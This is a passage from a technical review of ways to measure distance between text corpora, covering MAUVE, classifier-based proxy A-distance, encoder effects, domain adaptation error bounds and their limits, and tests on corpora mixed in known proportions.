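KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Comparing each histogram with a mixture keeps the divergence finite, as in the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The curve traces a trade-off between two kinds of mismatch. One coordinate falls when Q contains texts that are rare in P, and the other when Q lacks texts that are common in P.

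Identical histograms score 1. If the corpora have no clusters in common, the score depends only on the scaling constant c. It is 0.5 for c = 1 and 0.004 for c = 5, the software's default. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) reports a score of 0.004 for a generator that cycles through the most common words. This is the lowest possible score at the default setting, so it does not show how far apart two corpora with no shared clusters are.

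The number of clusters can change the result completely. With two clusters, the best division of the mild and extreme reviews puts 0 and 4 in one cluster and 6 and 10 in the other. Each cluster then contains half of each corpus, so MAUVE is 1, a perfect match. With three clusters, the mild reviews get their own cluster, the corpora no longer share a cluster, and MAUVE drops to its minimum.

People usually use one cluster for every ten texts, so a smaller sample also means coarser clusters. Franca and Tong compared the output of 12 language models with real web pages. All 12 had higher MAUVE scores with 128 texts per corpus than with 1,024, and one model fell from fourth place to eighth when the sample grew. Kornhardt and colleagues found that the score was still changing at 5,000 texts. So MAUVE scores from two papers are comparable only if the sample sizes and settings match.

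### Domain classifiers and proxy A-distance

One can also measure distance by training a classifier to tell which corpus a text came from. If it does no better than guessing on texts it has not seen, the corpora are alike as far as that classifier can tell. The proxy A-distance turns its error rate e on such held-out texts into a number between 0 and 2:

proxy A-distance = 2(1 − 2e)

| Held-out error, e | Proxy A-distance | A classifier with this error on the mild and extreme reviews |
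|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | guesses at random |
| 0.25 | 1 | calls a review extreme if it is below 2 |
| 0 | 2 | calls a review extreme if it is below 2 or above 8 |

The proxy A-distance approximates a quantity in a theoretical bound on a model's error in a new domain. Kashyap and colleagues write it as 1 − 2e instead of 2(1 − 2e), so values from different papers can differ by a factor of two for this reason alone.

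The error has to be measured on held-out texts, because a powerful classifier can memorise its training texts. Its error on those texts would then be zero, and even two random halves of one corpus would be at a distance of 2. The two corpora also need to be the same size. If 90% of the texts came from one corpus, a classifier that always predicted that corpus would have an error of 0.1 and give a distance of 1.6, even if both corpora came from the same source.

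In the table, a classifier limited to one cut-off gives half the distance that a classifier with two gives for the same two corpora. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, saw a similar effect when comparing human writing with paraphrases by GPT-4. They scored classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random pair of texts, one from each corpus, in the right order. Guessing gives 50%. A classifier that used only word counts reached 76.2%, and a small neural network that could also use word order reached 99.0%.

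Classifier scores also approach their maximum quickly. A paraphrase keeps most of the original's meaning, yet two corpora with nothing in common could hardly score above that 99.0%. A Wasserstein distance has no such ceiling, so it could still show which of two well-separated corpora is further away.

The baseline for a classifier may not be 50% either. Zhao and colleagues shuffled one author's blog posts and divided them into sets. Their neural network could still tell two of the sets apart, with an AUC of 52.0% using five passages from each post and 58.6% using 25. Each post has its own subject, and more passages per post make it easier for the classifier to detect subjects that happen to be more common in one set. Kilgarriff's random halves of the British National Corpus differed for the same reason.

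### Nearest neighbours and whole distributions

Some measures use only the distance from each text to the most similar text in the other corpus. Suppose one corpus has 99 texts at 0 and one at 10, and another has one at 0 and 99 at 10. Every text has an exact match in the other corpus, so the average distance to the nearest neighbour is zero, but the Wasserstein distance is 9.8 because 98 of the 100 texts have to move 10 units.

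Ackerman, Kour and Farchi (2023), in *Characterizing how ‘distributional’ NLP corpora distance metrics are*, tested which measures behave in each way. They took 50 pairs of paraphrased questions from Quora and put one version of each question in corpus A and the other in corpus B. They then made intermediate corpora by drawing some questions from each. A half-and-half mixture will often contain both versions of one question and neither version of another, so it matches A's range of topics less well than B does. But unlike B, it contains some of the exact questions in A.

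Energy distance, which uses all pairs of texts, tended to be greatest for intermediate mixtures and to fall again for A against B. The average Hausdorff distance, which averages nearest-neighbour distances in both directions, tended to be high for A against B because no question had an exact match. The Fréchet distance, MAUVE and a classifier all behaved more like energy distance. Only IRPR, which also averages nearest-neighbour distances, behaved more like the Hausdorff distance. IRPR comes from *Measuring the Measuring Tools* (2022), an earlier paper by the same group, Kour, Ackerman and colleagues. Several measures that count the texts within a neighbourhood did not closely resemble either pattern. The experiment used one encoder and a small set of short questions, so it is better evidence about how the measures work than about how they would rank large corpora.

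Nearest-neighbour distances are useful for checking whether the training data contains anything like each new text. They are poor at detecting a change in proportions, such as a rise in complaints, because each new complaint would still have a close neighbour among the old ones.

### Changing the encoder changes the ranking

Franca and Tong tested whether a ranking of text sets depends more on the encoder or on the distance measure. They used 16 sets of 1,024 texts each, 12 written by language models and four produced by simple rules such as repeating common words. They ranked the sets by distance from real web pages, using every combination of five encoders and four measures: MAUVE, Fréchet distance, energy distance and maximum mean discrepancy. With the encoder fixed, the four measures gave nearly the same ranking (average rank correlation 0.97). Changing the encoder moved one model from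 second place to ninth.

Some of the agreement between measures was easy to get because four of the 16 sets were gibberish. All the sets were attempts to imitate the same kind of text, whereas human-written corpora from separate domains may differ enough for most encoders to rank them alike. But the result undermines any close ranking that depends on a single encoder, and adding a second formula with the same encoder would do little to confirm such a ranking.

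For the Kullback-Leibler divergence and its relatives, passing texts through an encoder can reduce the divergence between two distributions but never increase it. Small distances are therefore especially suspect, because the encoder may have discarded what distinguishes the two corpora. Franca and Tong recommend reporting distances from several representations, including one that needs no encoder and measures how well a compression program fitted to one corpus compresses the other.

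### Source and language in the embeddings

Encoders can also keep differences that the user wants to ignore. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) embedded tweets by US senators and summaries of bills in Congress, then clustered them. Many clusters consisted mostly of tweets or mostly of bill summaries, even though the two sources cover the same subjects. When they embedded German and French summaries of the same Swiss court cases, the direction of greatest variation separated the two languages almost perfectly. Fan and colleagues suggest that training partly causes this, because encoders often learn from batches that each come from a single source, which can push different sources into separate regions of the space.

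Linear erasure makes the smallest adjustment to the embeddings that removes their linear correlation with the texts' source or language. In one multilingual search task, the share of searches that ranked the matching document first rose from 18% to 83% after erasure.

Whether source is a nuisance depends on the question. If a model trained on bills has to handle tweets, the difference in style is part of the shift, and a measure should include it. A researcher who wants to know whether senators tweet about the same subjects they legislate on would want to remove that difference. But erasure can't answer that question if each corpus comes from a single source. Removing all linear traces of the source makes the two centroids identical, so the distance between them is zero by construction and no linear classifier can beat guessing. The method is more useful when each corpus mixes several sources.

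Non-linear traces may also survive. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) checks for both kinds of trace and for damage to the embeddings' useful content, and concludes that no single score can establish that the removal worked.

### Numbers without natural units

Readers cannot judge whether two corpora are similar from a Fréchet distance of 12 alone. Multiplying every embedding by two would double the distance without changing how much the two sets of embeddings overlap. Some authors also report the squared distance, so a reported 12 may be a distance of about 3.5.

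Franca and Tong's results show that raw scores can be misleading. They tested two versions of a text generator called MDLM, one trained on web pages and one on news, against real text of the same kind. The news version had the better Fréchet score (84 against 372, where lower is better), but the web version had the better MAUVE score (0.83 against 0.69, where higher is better). The two collections also used texts of different lengths, so neither pair of scores is a fair comparison.

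One remedy is to rescale the distances. *Scaling and Distilling Text Embeddings for Better Diffusibility* (2026) removes the encoder's arbitrary scale by dividing distances between points by the typical distance between neighbouring real embeddings, which was 13.5 in one space and 12.4 in another. Kour and colleagues convert each measure's results to z-scores, the number of standard deviations above or below that measure's average. Z-scores make different measures comparable within one study, but the z-score for a pair of corpora depends on the other pairs in the study.

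Self-distance, the distance between two samples from the same source, is a more useful reference point. Kornhardt and colleagues report a self-distance of 2.07 for real web text. Text from the language models they tested was at distances of 19 to 71 from the same web text, so even the closest was about nine times as far away as another real sample. That ratio applies only to samples of 5,000 texts. With larger samples, self-distance shrinks towards zero while the distance between different sources does not, so the ratio would grow even if the models stayed the same.

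A second reference point is the distance between corpora that readers already know, such as two newspapers, or one source in successive years. Anyone who has read both the *Guardian* and the *Daily Mirror* has some sense of what Kilgarriff's distance between them means. Readers could interpret a Fréchet distance of 12 in the same way if it were reported with the distance between those two newspapers, computed with the same encoder and the same number of texts.

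## What theory says a distance can and cannot guarantee

The proxy A-distance comes from a theorem that limits how much error a model can make on new data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved it for models that choose between two labels. It applies to every model h in a model class H, which is the set of all models that training could have produced, such as every linear classifier over a fixed list of words:

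target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The source error is the share of source texts that h mislabels. Any two models in the class disagree on some share of source texts and some share of target texts. The divergence d is twice the largest gap between those two shares for any pair, so it lies between 0 and 2. The last term, λ, is the joint error, which is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any one model in the class can reach. With a source error of 5%, a divergence of 0.2 and a joint error of 4%, the target error is at most 5 + 10 + 4 = 19%.

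The proof compares h with h*, the model with the smallest joint error. If h mislabels a target text, then either h* mislabels it too or the two models disagree about it. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which the two models disagree on target texts. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½ d higher than the rate at which they disagree on source texts. They can disagree on a source text only if at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate on source texts is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus ½ d plus λ, where λ is the sum of the source and target errors of h*.

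When the distance is estimated from samples, the bound needs another term for sampling error, which can be very large. Ben-David and colleagues used linear classifiers over 1,600 words and word pairs, with 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews of each kind of product. They acknowledged that this was far too little data for their bounds to give meaningful numbers. At 5,000 reviews of each kind, their formula gives a sampling term of almost 10, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 1 would take about 730,000 reviews of each kind.

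### No distance between corpora as such

The divergence between the same two corpora depends on which models are in the class. In the earlier example, mild reviews have the numbers 4 and 6, extreme reviews have 0 and 10, and each model calls a review favourable if its number is above some cut-off. If the class includes models with cut-offs at 3 and 7, those two disagree about every mild review and agree about every extreme one, so d is 2, the maximum. If the class contains only models with cut-offs between 4 and 6, they all agree about every review in both corpora, so d is 0.

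Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, describe the two extremes for the class of models. If the class contains only a model that always answers yes and one that always answers no, the divergence is zero for every pair of corpora. If it contains every possible model, the divergence becomes the total variation distance, which compares the probabilities of all possible sets of texts. Nobody can estimate this distance reliably from samples, because whole texts rarely recur. Between these extremes, the divergence can still be zero for two different distributions if no pair of models in the class reveals the difference. Mohri, in *Adaptation Theory and Algorithms*, notes that a general version of the divergence is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality but is not, in general, a metric.

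A proxy A-distance from a linear classifier is therefore no guide to the divergence for large neural networks, because two such networks can disagree in many more ways than two linear classifiers can. The proxy can be too low even for linear models. In the example with unrestricted cut-offs, a domain classifier with one cut-off gives a proxy A-distance of 1, half the true divergence, because two models disagree on an interval and picking out an interval takes two cut-offs. Ben-David and colleagues point out that their estimate is a lower limit on d, whereas a guarantee needs an upper limit, which is computationally intractable to find for linear classifiers.

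### The joint error needs target labels

Unlabelled text is enough to estimate the divergence, but not the joint error λ. Measuring λ requires enough labelled target text to know how well a model does on it, and Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with that much would not need to adapt a model from elsewhere. For product reviews, they assumed that λ was negligible, since a classifier that weights words of praise positively and words of complaint negatively should work for any product.

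This is a plausible assumption for reviews, but researchers sometimes make it on weaker grounds. *Euclid's Gift* (2025), which trains models on geometry problems to improve their spatial reasoning, drops the term, arguing that sufficiently strong models should make almost no errors on either kind of task. A stronger model helps if the two tasks are merely difficult, but not if the same input has different correct answers in the source and the target.

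Most later bounds have the same problem. In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) list 25 published bounds, based on distances including maximum mean discrepancy and Wasserstein distance. They found that 22 contain a term that cannot be estimated without target labels, and that none of the papers proposing the bounds had calculated a bound's full value.

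### Two counterexamples

Suppose two companies label reviews drawn from the same distribution, but one codes favourable reviews as 1 and the other as 0. Any distance computed from the texts is zero, apart from sampling noise, yet a perfect model of the first company's labels gets all of the second's wrong. Any model that is right about a text for one company is wrong about it for the other, so its two error rates always add up to 1, and λ is 1. Partial disagreement is more likely in practice. If the companies disagree about 20% of texts, a perfect source model has a target error of 20%, and the distance is still zero.

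Now suppose the companies agree on the labels, but a website adds "posted from the app" to every target review. A domain classifier can identify target reviews by this tag alone, so its error is zero and the proxy A-distance is 2. The tag does not reduce the accuracy of a sentiment model that ignores it.

The table shows the terms of the bound for a model with no source error, chosen from a class that can represent the correct labels and use the tag.

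| Case | ½ d | λ | Bound on target error | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same texts, reversed labels | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Same labels, tagged target texts | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The bound of 1 in the second row is correct but uninformative. The class also contains a model that labels untagged reviews correctly and tagged reviews wrongly. No source review has a tag, so the source data cannot rule this model out, and the bound has to cover it. Removing every model that uses the tag from the class reduces both d and the bound to 0. Training would rarely produce a model that fails this way, but the theorem makes no assumptions about how training chooses among models that fit the source data. A large performance drop is therefore possible when the distance is large, but it does not necessarily occur.

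An encoder can turn a harmless difference into the first counterexample. In an example by Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, source texts lie between −1 and 0 on a line, and those in the upper half are positive. Target texts lie between 1 and 2, and those in the lower half are positive. The rule that only points between −½ and 1½ are positive labels both sets perfectly. An encoder then shifts both sets onto the interval from 0 to 1. The two sets now coincide, so every distance between them is zero, but each point is positive in one corpus and negative in the other. The joint error rises from 0 to 1 because the encoder has discarded information about which corpus each text came from.

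### When adaptation is impossible

Using the unlabelled target texts in training does not by itself prevent these failures. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines three assumptions that might help: a small divergence, a small joint error, and covariate shift, in which any given text has the same label in both corpora. The first two together are enough, as the bound shows, but covariate shift cannot replace either of them. If either is missing, then even under covariate shift, for any learning method and any amount of data there is a problem on which the method has at least a 50% chance of a target error of 50% or more.

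One of their examples uses evenly spaced points on a line. The source is the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target is the even-numbered points, all labelled 1. If each model has a single cut-off, d is close to zero, because any stretch of the line contains about the same share of each set. Covariate shift also holds, because no point is in both sets, so none can have two labels. Yet a model that fits the source perfectly labels every point 0 and mislabels the entire target.

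No method can do better without target labels. Consider a second problem that is identical except that the even-numbered points are labelled 0. A learner receives the same data in both problems, so it must give the same answer, and its target errors in the two problems add up to 1.

Two corpora of long texts resemble the odd and even points because they rarely share a document. When they share none, no labels can contradict covariate shift, so assuming it helps little unless one also assumes that similar texts tend to have the same label.

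A common remedy for covariate shift is to give more weight in training to source texts that more closely resemble the target. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues constructed two problems with the same source data and unlabelled target texts, so the available data cannot distinguish them. With enough data, reweighting lowers the target error from about 100% to nearly zero in one problem and raises it from about zero to nearly 100% in the other.

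The overview *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) shows that a stronger assumption does give a guarantee. If covariate shift holds and every text is at least C times as probable in the source as in the target, the target error is at most the source error divided by C. For example, if C is ½ and the source error is 4%, the target error is at most 8%. This bound needs neither a model class nor a joint-error term, but the assumption is very demanding. In the tag example, C is zero because tagged reviews never occur in the source.

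Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, showed that even this assumption may not make learning practical. Even when C is at least ½ and the learner knows a very simple class containing a perfect model for the target, the amount of data needed can grow with the square root of the number of possible texts. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ ten-word sequences. By their formula, reaching a target error of 10% with 90% confidence would then take about 8 × 10¹⁹ texts.

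That is a worst case, in which the label of one text reveals nothing about the labels of similar texts. If labels change mostly in regions where texts are sparse, copying the label of the nearest source text works, and Ben-David gives a bound on its error. But part of that bound shrinks so slowly in high dimensions that, for embeddings of 768 numbers, halving it would take 2⁷⁶⁹ times as many source texts.

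### Variables that the model cannot see

The covariate shift assumption may hold given all the variables relevant to a label but fail given only those a model can observe. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) distinguishes two causes. Some variables, such as who wrote or labelled the text, are not in it, and the encoder loses others that are in the text.

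They start from a standard way to estimate a model's loss (its average penalty for errors) on unlabelled target text. It reweights the source texts to resemble the target and combines this with a second model that predicts the loss. They then add an allowance for what the representation leaves out:

worst-case target loss = estimated loss + ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

One can calculate σ and ν from the data. σ measures how poorly the representation predicts the loss, and ν grows as the source and target representations move apart. The other three factors describe the omitted variables. C_Y is how much they would improve the prediction of the loss, C_D is how much they would change the weights, and ρ is how closely those two effects are related. One cannot calculate these three without the omitted variables, so the user has to choose plausible values.

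Lin and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, using the MATH collection of competition problems as the source. The targets were two altered versions, one with superficial changes such as new numbers and one with changes to the logic. The standard estimate was too optimistic for both, and more so when the logic had changed. Several simpler representations, including those from BERT, gave ν² close to 1, the value for no shift, even for the problems with new logic. GPT-4.1's value was much larger, so a distance computed with BERT would have missed most of a shift that mattered.

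They also trained models to minimise the worst-case loss. Artificial labels on Amazon reviews let them hide known variables from the model, and the benefit over the standard method grew with the strength of those variables. With real labels, a moderate allowance for hidden variables improved results, but increasing it further eventually made them worse. The best value of the product ρ · C_Y · C_D was about 0.8 for sentences divided by the emotion their writers intended and about 0.06 for hate speech on Reddit and Gab.

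Finding these best values requires target labels. When these are unavailable, Lin and colleagues suggest estimating the product by comparing a simple representation with a richer one. This comparison can show what the simple representation loses, but not the influence of a variable that is absent from the text. The method also assumes that every combination of text and omitted variables in the target can occur in the source. That assumption rules out the reversed-label example, where the omitted variable is which company did the labelling.

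### Where the bound is informative

Defenders of the bound can reply that these failures come from violated assumptions or badly chosen classes. If covariate shift holds and the class contains the true labelling rule, that rule makes no errors on either corpus, so λ is zero. The bound then depends only on the source error and the divergence, and estimating them requires no target labels. But the class must be small enough to keep the divergence low, which can conflict with including the true rule. A class that could label the odd and even points correctly would also separate them perfectly, so d would be 2.

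Breitholtz and Johansson tested four later bounds on digit images and X-rays, under favourable conditions where covariate shift held and the source covered the target. In their standard form, all four bounds allowed an error above 100%. Some became tight after the researchers used part of the training data to set the starting point of the calculation. Informative guarantees are therefore possible for neural networks, but these tests do not show that they are possible for text, where the source may not cover the target.

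The theory can also be useful when its error bounds are too loose to be informative. For the product reviews, Ben-David and colleagues found that a proxy for the divergence correlated well with the loss from training on one product and testing on another, even though for books and DVDs the distance alone was well above ½. They also worked out how to combine plentiful source labels with a few target labels. For values close to those in their data, the theory implies that it is best to ignore the source entirely once there are about 3,130 labelled target reviews, however many source reviews are available. In their experiments, the weighting of source and target data that minimised the bound also gave low error.

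The bound has influenced training methods most. A domain-adversarial network trains an encoder to support accurate predictions on labelled source texts while preventing a domain classifier from telling source from target. These goals correspond to the first two terms of the bound. Kashyap and colleagues list applications to sentiment analysis, machine translation, name recognition, and adapting a grammatical tagger from news to tweets. Researchers still use the bound to justify new methods, as in *Trust-Aware Joint Feature-Prediction Discrepancy for Robust Domain Adaptation* (2026).

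These methods do not control the third term, and too much alignment can increase it. Suppose complaints make up 10% of source reviews and 50% of target reviews, and an encoder gives both sets the same distribution of embeddings. Any model that uses these embeddings predicts complaints at the same rate in both sets, so its error rates on source and target must add up to at least 40 percentage points. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved a weaker limit that also covers partial alignment. When they trained domain-adversarial networks on images of digits, target accuracy rose quickly and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving.

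A newer approach tightens the bound by considering only the model that someone intends to use. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, search for a rival that agrees with this model on source texts and disagrees with it as much as possible on target texts. They add the difference between the two disagreement rates, plus a sampling term, to the model's source error. The result is valid if the true labels do not produce a larger difference than the rival does. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) warns that if the search misses the worst rival, the bound looks tighter but may be false.

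This theory fits pretrained language models less well because it compares one source with one target, while these models learn from a vast mixture of text before being adapted to a task. *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (2026) concludes that existing domain adaptation theory is not enough to analyse these models' errors.

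## Tests on corpora mixed in known proportions

Testing whether a measure ranks differences correctly requires pairs of corpora whose correct order is already known. Kilgarriff and Rose made such corpora, which they called known-similarity corpora, by mixing two kinds of text in gradually changing proportions. In one series, the first corpus is all *Guardian* articles, the second is 90% *Guardian* and 10% *The Art Newspaper*, the third is 80% and 20%, and so on up to the eleventh, which is all *Art Newspaper*.

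The actual distances remain unknown, but some of their orderings follow from the mixing. The second and third corpora must be closer to each other than the first and fourth, because the step from second to third lies inside the step from first to fourth. A measure's accuracy is the percentage of such nested comparisons that it gets right, and guessing would get about half. In a series of n corpora, n − i pairs are i steps apart, and each of them contains i(i + 1)/2 − 1 smaller pairs, so the number of comparisons is

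Σ (n − i) · (i(i + 1)/2 − 1), summed over i from 1 to n

For 11 corpora, this gives 660.

Pairs that are not nested have no agreed order, even when they are the same number of steps apart. Suppose one source contains only the word "film" and the other only "movie", and each mixture has 100 words. The chi-square score is 10.5 between pure "film" and a mixture with 10% "movie". It is 2.0 between mixtures with 50% and 60% "movie". Both pairs differ by ten percentage points, but the first difference introduces a new word, while the second only makes a common word more common. Neither result is wrong, so the test leaves out such comparisons.

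### Word counts and perplexity

Kilgarriff and Rose took seven newspapers and periodicals from the British National Corpus and paired each with every other, which gave 21 series of between 5 and 11 corpora. They cut the text into 10,000-word blocks, shuffled them and put ten in each corpus, without using any block twice. They chose sources that were only moderately distinct because chi-square and rank correlation had both scored 100% in earlier trials with very different sources.

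They ran every measure on four of the series, each of which mixed the *Guardian* with another publication. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each measure got right. The three versions of perplexity differ in how they treat unknown words.

| Mixed with the *Guardian* | Rank correlation | Chi-square | Perplexity, three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Accountancy* | 93.3 | 91.3 | 80.4 to 82.2 |
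| *The Art Newspaper* | 95.6 | 93.0 | 83.8 to 84.0 |
| *British Medical Journal* | 95.6 | 97.3 | 88.8 to 89.1 |
| *Environment Digest* | 99.7 | 99.3 | 84.4 to 87.1 |

Rank correlation scored higher on three of these four series, but chi-square did better overall, winning 13 of the 21 series to rank correlation's five, with three ties. A gap of two points on a single series means little, because the 660 comparisons in a full series reuse the same 55 distances, so one odd corpus can change the results of many comparisons at once.

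The order of similarity implied by the known proportions can also be wrong. Kilgarriff and Rose gave the example of a *Guardian* finance supplement ending up in one corpus and an issue of *Accountancy* full of political stories in another. A good measure could then be marked wrong for detecting the true order. Kilgarriff and Rose relied on large enough corpora and many series to average out such accidents.

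### Genre, topic, time and region

The British sources differed in subject and style at once. Fothergill, Cook and Baldwin, in *Evaluating a Topic Modelling Approach to Measuring Corpus Similarity*, built series that mostly varied one thing. They varied genre by mixing blogs, reviews and forum posts, all about the Linux operating system, and topic by mixing writing about Linux with writing about language technology. They varied time by mixing *New York Times* stories from 2005 with stories from the same months of 2006, and region by mixing the *New York Times* with a news service from Los Angeles and Washington. They built eight new series and reused five of the British ones.

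They also tested a new measure based on a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same documents. The measure compares how much of each corpus belongs to each group. On average over the 13 series, its best version got 91.4% of comparisons right. Chi-square got 91.8% with the 500 most common words and 93.9% with 4,000. Perplexity got 83.2%, and a version that ignored word order got 49.9%, no better than guessing. One possible reason for perplexity's low scores is that cross-entropy includes an entropy term. An even mixture of two sources has a more varied vocabulary than either source, so its perplexity can be high even under a model trained on a nearly identical mixture.

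The best measure varied with the kind of difference between the corpora. Chi-square scored highest on both regional series and on two of the three genre series. When topic varied, a topic model scored 97.6% and chi-square 97.3%. On the two series that varied time, a topic model scored highest on one and perplexity on the other, with chi-square two to three points behind. But Fothergill and colleagues tried 15 versions of the topic model, six of chi-square and five of perplexity, so the topic model had more chances to score highest on any one series.

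The regional scores, 98.6% and 99.8%, are probably too high. The corpora took news stories in date order, so later corpora in a series also contained later stories. A measure that responded only to the date could therefore have got many of the comparisons right without detecting any regional difference. Fothergill and colleagues noticed this drift and limited it by keeping each regional series within three months.

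### Other languages

Li and Dunn used pairs of samples instead of stepped mixtures. For each of 39 languages, they drew the pairs from tweets, web pages and Wikipedia, and tested whether a measure could distinguish same-source pairs from different-source pairs. They set a cut-off using training data and applied it to 600 new pairs.

With samples of 25,000 words, chi-square was at least 97.7% accurate in every language, and rank correlation was at least 97% accurate in all but Tagalog, where it scored 90.2%. The straight-line distance between word counts was less reliable, falling to 62.4% for Slovenian. Li and Dunn chose rank correlation for a final test on unseen text, using the 5,000 most common words or letter sequences in each language. It was at least 96% accurate in every language, even when they picked these from Bible translations, news commentary and film subtitles instead of from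 the three sources.

These results are good evidence that word counts work for languages other than English. They are weaker evidence about which measure is best, because telling tweets from Wikipedia is easy and most scores were at or near 100%. Similarity values also cannot be compared across languages. They ran from about 0 to 0.4 for Estonian, while many Swedish pairs fell between 0.6 and 0.7, so a similarity of 0.6 would be very high in Estonian and low in Swedish.

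### Measures based on embeddings

Kour and colleagues extended the mixture test to embedding-based measures. They used two pairs of sources, all containing short texts. One pair combined users' requests in ten domains with questions to an online bank, and the other combined requests to a flight booking system with questions from Yahoo. Each mixture had 100 texts, and each series had 7 or 12 mixtures.

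Besides accuracy, they calculated three other scores. Monotonicity is the rank correlation between the number of steps separating two mixtures and the distance between them. Linearity is how well a straight line fits that relationship. Robustness to size is how close the distances calculated on samples of 50 to 2,850 texts are to the distance calculated on 3,000 texts. The best possible value of all four scores is 1.

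Two of their measures draw a neighbourhood around each text's embedding, just large enough to hold its five nearest neighbours in the same corpus. One of them, precision and recall, counts how many texts in each corpus fall inside any neighbourhood of the other. In the other measure, density counts how many neighbourhoods each text falls into, and coverage counts how many neighbourhoods contain a text from the other corpus. The Zipf measure compares how steeply word frequencies fall with rank. The table shows the results for 12 mixtures, with the banking pair first in each cell and the flight pair second.

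| Measure | Accuracy | Monotonicity | Linearity | Robustness to size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE | 0.89, 0.98 | 0.91, 0.94 | 0.93, 0.95 | 0.98, 1.00 |
| Chi-square | 0.85, 0.94 | 0.87, 0.96 | 0.77, 0.86 | 0.99, 1.00 |
| Fréchet distance | 0.81, 0.90 | 0.70, 0.75 | 0.76, 0.82 | 0.82, 0.92 |
| Classifier | 0.70, 0.83 | 0.74, 0.84 | 0.77, 0.85 | 0.97, 0.99 |
| Zipf | 0.73, 0.78 | 0.63, 0.64 | 0.67, 0.66 | 0.85, 0.74 |
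| Density and coverage | 0.86, 0.60 | 0.89, 0.62 | 0.92, 0.76 | 0.83, 0.99 |
| IRPR (nearest neighbours) | 0.71, 0.59 | 0.54, 0.26 | 0.60, 0.34 | 0.95, 0.95 |
| Precision and recall | 0.69, 0.47 | 0.59, 0.24 | 0.67, 0.52 | 0.91, 0.89 |

MAUVE was the most accurate on both pairs. Density and coverage came second on the banking pair but sixth on the flight pair, so a researcher who had tested only the banking pair would have trusted them far too much. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, ran six pairs of measures of this kind, including density and coverage, through simple checks on artificial data, such as two clouds of points with different centres. Every measure failed many of the checks.

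MAUVE's near-perfect robustness to sample size seems to contradict the findings of Franca and Tong and of Kornhardt and colleagues, whose MAUVE scores kept changing as samples grew. Flight requests and Yahoo questions probably share almost no clusters, so MAUVE would look stable because it would be close to its minimum at any sample size.

Linearity is also a questionable requirement. The Wasserstein distance between exact mixtures of two sources is proportional to the difference in their mixing proportions, while the energy distance is proportional to the square of that difference. Both put every nested comparison in the right order, but only the Wasserstein distance would get a perfect score for linearity.

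Chi-square performed best in the earlier tests and MAUVE in this one, perhaps because the tests used corpora of such different sizes. Kilgarriff and Rose had about 100,000 words in each corpus, whereas 100 short questions contain too few words for reliable counts. Shade and Altmann also found that embeddings did better than word counts on short samples. But none of these mixture tests compared chi-square and MAUVE at several corpus sizes, and Kour and colleagues used only one encoder.

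The expected order holds only if the sources differ in something the measure is meant to detect. This is why most measures did not reproduce that order on the paraphrased questions of Ackerman and colleagues.

### Text from a model in training

Kour and colleagues also tried a series of corpora made without mixing. They trained a language model on 1,000 sentences from a dataset, had it generate about 1,000 sentences, and repeated this many times. As training went on, the generated text should have become more like the dataset. They used the bank questions and headlines from the news site HuffPost.

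Chi-square tracked the gradual change less accurately than the other measures. The Fréchet distance and IRPR still separated generated text from real text after many rounds. The Zipf distance rose instead of falling.

The Zipf distance rose because the word frequencies really did move away from those of the dataset. In the real bank questions, the number of different words divided by the total number of words was 0.299. In the generated text, it was 0.295 after the first round and 0.322 after the fortieth. The text was becoming more like the dataset in meaning but less like it in variety of words, so this series has no single correct order. Stepped mixing avoids this problem because all properties of the text shift together from one source towards the other.

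### Separating two kinds of change

*Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* splits the Wasserstein distance into two scores. Fidelity is high when every topic in a candidate corpus is close to some topic in a reference corpus. Diversity is high when the candidate covers the reference's topics in similar proportions. The paper tests fidelity by starting with a candidate on the same ten topics as the reference and replacing those topics one at a time with unrelated ones. Fidelity fell by about 0.01 with each replacement, both for scientific papers and for Wikipedia articles.

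In a second test, the candidate started with one of the reference's ten topics and gained the others one by one. Diversity rose in all ten collections tested, while fidelity showed a significant trend in only two. A single distance would have shrunk in this test and grown in the first, but it would not have shown whether the candidate had the wrong topics or too few of them.

### Distances on different lines

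Each series mixes two sources, and the test compares distances only within a series. The *Guardian* and *Accountancy* differ greatly in subject, while the *Guardian* and the popular daily *Today* differ mainly in style. A measure that counts only grammatical words such as "the" and "of" might put *Today* further from the *Guardian* than *Accountancy* is, while one that counts only nouns might do the opposite, even if both measures ordered both series perfectly. The test gives no reason to prefer either result. Kilgarriff and Rose proposed investigating a measure with separate scores for grammatical words and other words, to see whether it could distinguish style from subject.

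They also pointed out that corpora can differ by containing different varieties of language or the same varieties in different proportions. The mixtures directly test only differences in proportions, so they are a good model of a rise in complaints on a review site, but a poorer one of a move from film reviews to tweets.

### No model in the test

The right answers depend only on the mixing proportions, so a measure can score perfectly by detecting a difference between the sources that has no effect on a model. If only one source carried the tag "posted from the app", counting it would rank all the mixtures correctly, even though the tags need not affect a sentiment model.

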